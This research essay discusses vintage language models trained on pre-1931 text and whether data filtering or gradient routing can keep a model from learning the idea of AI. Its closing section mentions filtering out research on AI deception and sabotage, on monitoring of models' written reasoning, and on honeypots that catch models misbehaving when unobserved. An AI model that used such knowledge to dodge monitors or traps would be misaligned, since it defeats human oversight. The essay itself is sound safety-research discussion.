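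Luo and colleagues came closer to a systematic test of concepts with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. They asked it to define nine words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. It defined a train as a row of railway cars and a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive", but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses. The model had evidently learned some industrial meanings, though it wrongly tied wheels in general to locomotives. None of the nine words meant an automaton or a calculating machine, and a definition shows only one of the meanings a model may have learned.

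Vintage models in other languages would have different stories to draw on. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model trained on pre-modern Chinese works. The Chinese classic *Liezi* includes a story about a craftsman who shows a king an artificial man made of leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The figure sings and dances, but can't speak once the king has its heart removed. A model trained on this story could learn the idea of an artificial being with working parts, even if its training text never mentioned robots or Babbage's engines.

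### Could a vintage model discover what came next?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This resembles the question about AI because in both cases the model has to reach an idea that isn't in its training text.

Relativity has two advantages as a test. By 1911, Einstein had published part of the problem in his early work on gravity and light, and much of the necessary mathematics was also in print. The result is easy to check, because the finished theory explains a known discrepancy of about 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit. In 1930, by contrast, few people, if any, were asking how a machine might learn language from text, and no measurement could confirm that a model had found the right answer.

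Levine and colleagues propose similar tests with inventions and discoveries from after 1930. Their examples are a 1935 helicopter patent, a 1942 photocopying patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Turing's paper is particularly relevant because it describes the universal machine, the first premise of the argument from computing and neuroscience. In 1928, the logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had published the problem Turing was working on, but in German, and Talkie's corpus is almost entirely in English. The team hasn't reported trying to get Talkie to rediscover Turing's machine.

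GPT-1900, also known as Machina Mirabilis, has a cutoff of 1900, before special and general relativity. People have tried to get it to rediscover later physics, but its results on simpler tasks are a reason to be cautious about any apparent success. Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, where guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. They also tested whether the models could give the correct year and details for events before their cutoffs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

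| Model | Text up to | Weights (billions) | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | Not tested |

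GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so it would be surprising if it could derive relativity. Its chat version was also trained to answer questions using text that modern language models wrote freely, which could include later physics. A correct remark about curved space could have come from this post-training or from a question that hinted at the answer.

TimeCapsule couldn't fully answer any question about events from its own period, so its mention of a diseased lung is even less likely to have been a careful interpretation of the word "computer".

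### Poor scans, modern judges and missing decades

Talkie is the strongest vintage model in the table, but on the easier science questions it does only a little better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many weights. Small modern models struggle to combine facts they learned separately, and the same difficulty could explain a vintage model's failure to reach the idea of a learned language machine.

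Transcription errors also make it harder for a model to learn the parts of the idea that its corpus does contain. Nobody published books in digital form before 1931, so all the training text has to come from scans of printed pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but tend to insert modern facts.

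The wording of the questions also matters. Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test about everyday activities in older prose, so that baking cookies could become baking biscuits at the hearth. GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3 to 36.0 per cent and TypewriterLM's from 36.2 to 40.0, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Talkie's hardly changed. A fair test of what models make of thinking machines should therefore use the language of the period, unlike the questions about digital computers and programming.

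Modern models can also influence a vintage model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated Talkie's answers during post-training, and the developers then trained Talkie on selected conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably gave its behaviour some modern traits. After post-training, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern web article.

Post-training also raised Talkie's score on events before 1931 from 2.9 to 34.5 per cent in the test by Luo and colleagues. The base model had probably learned many of the facts but couldn't answer questions reliably. But some facts could have come from the conversations with Claude, and so could an opinion about machines. Testing the base model would avoid this problem.

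Even then, its answers wouldn't necessarily reflect what people thought in 1930, because lacking most later knowledge doesn't make a vintage model good at using what people knew at the time. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, found that Talkie was only modestly good at writing in the style of a chosen decade. Recent reasoning models scored above 90 per cent on its questions about historical knowledge and on filling gaps in passages. The chat version of Talkie did poorly even at filling gaps, but it did better than GPT-4o at writing longer passages that might have appeared in a given historical context.

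The hardest problem to correct is that Talkie's training text, unlike its modern twin's, lacks the decades of writing since 1930 on almost every subject, including electronics, genetics and space travel as well as AI. If the twin understands a learning machine and Talkie doesn't, the reason may be text about AI, or it may be ordinary text about computers.

Because the weights of Talkie's base version are public, a team could supply some of the missing knowledge by training one copy further on explanations of Turing's universal machine, logical nerve cells, changing connections and letter prediction. The explanations would use the language of 1930 and never mention artificial minds. A second copy would get the same amount of text about unrelated discoveries, such as antibiotics and the movement of continents. If only the first copy could continue a story about a machine that learns to write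 letters, the lack of that knowledge had probably limited Talkie. If neither could, the team should put the same explanations in the prompt, since a model of this size may fail to combine ideas learned from separate documents.

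## Why is the adjacent text so hard to remove?

A developer who wanted a model that couldn't work out the idea of AI from its parts might try to remove explanations of Turing's machine and letter prediction from a modern corpus, along with the robot stories, the philosophy of mind and the neuroscience. This would be much harder than adding the explanations to a vintage model's training text, which would be fairly easy. A filter would have to deal with words that AI shares with other subjects, passages about AI in documents about something else, and ideas that belong to two fields at once.

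### Words, passages and ideas

Many words used in writing about AI also have other uses. An "agent" may sell houses, spy for a government or cause a disease, "learning" may be what children do at school, and a "neural network" may be a group of living nerve cells. A blocklist that includes these words will remove a great deal of text that has nothing to do with AI, but leaving them out will let through a great deal that does.

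When a word has several meanings, the surrounding words usually show which one is intended. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which can belong to medicine or to computer security, and their classifier uses the text on both sides of a word to decide. Such a classifier should rarely mistake an estate agent for a computer program, so the main problem with shared words is the cost of running the classifier. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of detecting text about weapons. The most accurate one in their tests used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but running it on the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so they relied on a much smaller model.

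Stray passages are harder to remove. A 60,000-word cookbook may include one paragraph complaining about recipes written by chatbots. A filter that works on whole documents either discards the cookbook or keeps the paragraph, and even a short passage can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French although its developers had trained it on English pages, apparently because some of those pages quoted a little French.

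A filter can also remove a harmless document because of a passing mention. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament in Texas, presumably because it mentions that Covid-19 ended the event after one day. It also removed a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

A filter that works on single tokens could keep the cookbook and remove the complaint, but the words around a gap still carry information. If a filter hides two words in "The hotel replaced its night porter with a … … that answers guests in nine languages", the sentence still describes a thing that talks and does a porter's job. Rathi and Radford also tried leaving the unwanted words visible without training the model to predict them. They point out that a model might then learn something about those words from their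 context.

Ideas that belong to two fields are the hardest to remove, because somebody has to decide whether texts about them count as AI, and even a better classifier can only reproduce that decision. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that certain dopamine cells respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. They described this with equations from research on learning machines, so a textbook chapter on dopamine may explain a method of machine learning without mentioning machines. Turing's 1950 paper raises the same difficulty because it is about computing, philosophy and AI at once.

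### What a good filter misses and what it wastes

Suppose a corpus has one million documents, and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, are about AI. A filter with 99 per cent recall catches 19,800 of these and misses 200. If its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, it also wrongly removes 49,000 of the other 980,000 documents. Only 29 per cent of the 68,800 documents it removes are about AI.

In general, if a share π of the documents is on the unwanted topic,

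precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

Precision is low in the example because there are 49 other documents for each one about AI, so a small error rate on the others wrongly removes more documents than there are about AI. To reach 90 per cent precision with the same recall, the filter could wrongly remove at most 2,200 documents, a false-positive rate of about 0.22 per cent.

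In a corpus of 500 million documents, the same rates would leave 100,000 missed documents instead of 200. The pretraining corpus in *Deep Ignorance* has about 410 million documents, averaging roughly 1,200 tokens each. At that length, the 100,000 missed documents would contain about 120 million tokens, or as much text as a thousand novels.

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98 per cent in tests, with a precision of 58 per cent on one set of documents and 44 per cent on another. Precision on the web was probably much lower, because about a third of the documents in the second set were on the target subject. On the pretraining corpus, the blocklist flagged 8.42 per cent of documents. When the team also required a probability of at least 0.5 from their classifier, the filter removed 0.94 per cent. If the classifier was roughly right, only about one in nine of the flagged documents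 was on the subject.

Now suppose the developer also tries to remove adjacent text. The table below adds one subject at a time, keeping recall at 99 per cent and the false-positive rate at 5 per cent. The subject sizes are invented.

| Target | Target documents | Documents removed | Share of removed documents about AI | Target documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 20,000 | 68,800 | 29% | 200 |
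| Also stories of artificial beings | 30,000 | 78,200 | 25% | 300 |
| Also philosophy of mind | 35,000 | 82,900 | 24% | 350 |
| Also neuroscience | 50,000 | 97,000 | 20% | 500 |
| Also computing | 150,000 | 191,000 | 10% | 1,500 |

Most of the extra loss comes from computing. The exact figure depends on the invented sizes, but computing is probably the largest of these subjects on the web, which is full of software manuals, programming forums and laptop reviews. A constant false-positive rate is also optimistic, because a wider subject has more related subjects that a filter can confuse with it, such as electronics, mathematics and office work. If the rate rose to 10 per cent when the developer added computing, the filter would remove 233,500 documents, or nearly a quarter of the corpus.

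The widest filter also misses more target documents than the narrowest, because there are more to find. In a corpus of 500 million documents, it would miss 750,000 documents on the five subjects. These would very likely include some textbooks, and a few textbooks contain all four premises of the argument from computing and neuroscience. A model may not learn much from a textbook that appears only once in its corpus, but the developer couldn't count on that.

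### Why weapons knowledge is easier to remove

A filter for adjacent text would lack several advantages that *Deep Ignorance* had. *Deep Ignorance* built its blocklist from 15,231 biology papers that experts had already classed as relevant to weapons. It used a language model to extract technical terms from those papers, and kept a term only if they accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in the labelled collection. This left 6,178 terms, such as "canarypox virus" and "viral assembly", and the filter flagged a document only if it contained at least two of them.

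Someone who tried the same method on golem legends would get words like "clay", "rabbi" and "servant". Nearly all of them also occur in many other types of text, so they would fail the 40 per cent test. The biology team could also use an existing collection of papers and test questions, which had cost more than $200,000 to make and in effect defined the limits of the subject. Nobody has made a similar collection for the concepts that make up the idea of an artificial mind.

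The next table shows the percentage of questions that three of the team's models answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on both tests of hazardous biology. In one test, the model sees four options and picks one. The other test is harder to pass by clever guessing, because the model never sees the options together and the team checks which answer it assigns the highest probability.

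| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The classifier apparently preserved some general ability without letting much hazardous knowledge back in. But the scores on the general tests are noisy. On one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, scores ranged from 47 to 54 per cent across the team's four combinations of filters, presumably for reasons that had little to do with biology. A difference of a point or two between filters is therefore hard to interpret.

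Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of detector for text about weapons. One counted a document as harmful if a language model specialised in weapons text could predict it much better than an ordinary model could. They chose a different detector, a small model that they had trained further on labelled examples. Filtering with it reduced accuracy on weapons questions by 33 per cent relative to chance, but this was a fall of less than three percentage points, from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Setting the threshold too strictly mainly harmed the knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology in the language model trained on the filtered text.

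The most accurate detector in their tests made a poor filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than the small model on documents that language models had written for the test. But when the team had the small model and then Claude check the real corpus, the model trained on what remained scored slightly higher on weapons questions instead of lower. The team suspects that the real documents were too different from the artificial ones. Anyone building a filter for adjacent text would face the same risk, since they would probably have to start with artificial examples too.

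Filtering single tokens seems to be more precise than filtering whole documents. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, token filtering had a 7,000-fold effect on their largest model, compared with about thirtyfold for document filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, and had no visible effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

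However, token filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Stricter thresholds can compensate for this in larger models, but they also make the models somewhat worse at everything else. Labels for adjacent text would contain many errors, because people wouldn't agree on the right answers.

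The filtered models' internal activity also still distinguished medical words from other words almost as well as that of unfiltered models, although it did not distinguish well between branches of medicine. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model trained without text about AI might likewise detect that a passage was about something missing from its training, without being able to identify the subject.

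All three teams wanted to remove knowledge of particular facts. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, and that it may not work for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

The idea of an artificial mind fits neither description well. It is more definite than a tendency to be rude, but it doesn't depend on any particular set of documents. A developer can remove the method for growing a certain virus by removing every account of it. But if they remove every golem legend and *Frankenstein*, the story of the sorcerer's broom remains. Even without any stories of artificial beings, ordinary novels would still describe servants who take orders too literally and apprentices who overtake their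 masters.

Rathi and Radford call filtering a "blunt instrument" because a classifier detects text about a subject, whereas the aim is to remove text that makes a model good at that subject. Some text that strongly influences what a model learns may not look relevant, as Misra and Mahowald found in their grammar experiment.

### Deleting the knowledge after training

A different approach is to train the model on all the text, store what it learns about one subject in a known part of the network, and delete that part afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that examples about the chosen subject change only the part reserved for it.

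This method tolerates missing labels better than a filter does. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and tied the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which the team had labelled. They call this absorption. Once the reserved part exists, it also helps the model predict related text. That leaves less error for training to correct, so the network doesn't learn the same thing again elsewhere.

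Absorption could help a lot with adjacent text. Labelling the word "robot" might be enough to draw in text about golems and clockwork dolls that no blocklist would catch. But it might also draw in text about washing machines and lathes, and the researcher can't choose exactly where it stops.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, the team labelled 20 words related to viruses and disease. Deleting the reserved part initially damaged the model's prediction of ordinary web text even more than its prediction of hazardous biology. The team repaired the model with a little more training on web text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two documents on hazardous biology. Afterwards, the average surprisal per token was still 0.18 nats above its original level for hazardous biology, but only 0.03 above it for web text.

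In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and compared it with a narrow and a wide filter. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring the effect of widening a filter to include neighbouring subjects. They trained models with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The narrow filter removed only articles classed as biology. The wide filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and articles on the earth and the environment, since these often contain some biology.

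The wide filter removed more knowledge of biology than the narrow one, but also made the model worse at the other three subjects. Routing removed more biology than either filter. It preserved the neighbouring subjects better than the wide filter, though not as well as the narrow one. A model trained with routing needed about 5 per cent more computing power to reach the same general ability.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much a model learns from unlabelled text. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, and tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. The unlabelled text contained 144 million tokens, but after they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model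 learn from all 144 million.

These results are promising, but the models are tiny by current standards, and the team measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions. Some kinds of knowledge also depend on each other, and routing doesn't change that. For example, what a model knows about the universal machine probably helps it to understand software. If the network stores this knowledge in one place, deleting it will also harm the model's understanding of software, but if the knowledge is stored in several places, some of it will survive. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm another, and claim only that their method plausibly achieves a better trade-off.

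Routing is also less suitable as a test of reconstruction than as a safety measure. The model still reads about AI during training, and traces of what it learned may remain outside the deleted part. If it later used the idea correctly, nobody could tell whether it had worked the idea out or partly remembered it. Routing could still help with the other half of the problem, since one training run gives two closely matched models, one before the deletion and one after.

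### Does a wide filter ruin general knowledge?

In the experiments so far, models have lost little general ability when many documents were removed from their training data. Tice and colleagues' AI filter removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents, and general ability hardly changed. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly as much, and the MMLU score fell by less than two points.

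In the Wikipedia experiment, both filters worsened the model's predictions only on subjects close to biology, and slightly improved them for articles on culture, geography and history. Shilov and colleagues had kept the total amount of training the same, so the filtered models trained more on these other subjects.

But a filter for adjacent text is supposed to remove the subjects close to AI, and Tice and colleagues' filter left most of them in place. We therefore can't infer much from its results about how much a wider filter would weaken a model. Judging by the Wikipedia experiment, a model trained without text on computing, neuroscience or philosophy of mind would probably still do well on Roman history. It would be much worse at the removed subjects and somewhat worse at related ones.

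Test scores for individual subjects would help to check this, but nobody seems to have published them for computing, philosophy and neuroscience. *Deep Ignorance* only separates biology from the other subjects on MMLU, while Rathi and Radford distinguish medicine, biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects. MMLU has questions on computer science, philosophy and electrical engineering, though no separate subject for neuroscience. Testing the existing models on these could fill in some of the missing scores with little extra work.

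An overall score can hide a serious loss in one subject. MMLU has 57 subjects, with four options per question. Suppose all subjects count equally and a model scores 53 per cent in each. If its score in one subject falls to 25 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve, the average falls by 28/57, or about half a point. If this happens in all four computing subjects, the average falls by about two points. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained had the same overall score as its unfiltered twin. That makes a collapse across computing unlikely, but the filtered model could still know almost nothing about machine learning without any visible effect on the average.

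Exams also miss some kinds of loss altogether. *Deep Ignorance* warns that removing so much data may affect a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests don't cover. A model trained without philosophy of mind might pass an exam in medicine and still give a poor answer to a family asking whether a relative in a coma could be in pain.

How much usefulness a model would lose probably depends a lot on the subject removed. Stories of artificial beings are a small part of literature, and a model could do most useful work without them. Losing philosophy of mind and neuroscience would matter more, especially for questions about psychology and medicine. Losing computing would do the most damage, because programming is one of the main things people use language models for. But computing texts also contain the universal machine and much of what a model would need to get from the idea of a talking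 statue to that of a machine that calculates. A developer could therefore remove the robot stories with little loss, but removing the more important parts of the idea would make the model far less useful.

### A smaller target

Many developers wouldn't want a model to be ignorant of AI anyway, because it would be less help with safety research and policy, as one of the researchers behind the filtered model warned.

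But the results of Tice and colleagues suggest that a filter can change how a model behaves without erasing the idea of AI. Adding text about well-behaved AIs worked even better. A developer who only wants better behaviour therefore has little reason to remove text about golems or Turing machines.

A developer who wants to keep a model ignorant of its own situation has more reason to filter, but could remove something narrower than the whole idea of AI. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford mention filtering information about how people monitor a model's written reasoning and about honeypots, which are staged situations that test whether a model misbehaves when it thinks it can get away with it. Rathi and Radford suppose that their results would carry over, but they haven't tested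 this.

Their guess is reasonable, because this material resembles weapons knowledge more than it resembles a golem legend. It has a technical vocabulary, much of it comes from a few places, and it contains details that a model couldn't easily work out. A model might infer what AI is, and even that people may set traps for it, without being able to describe the traps.
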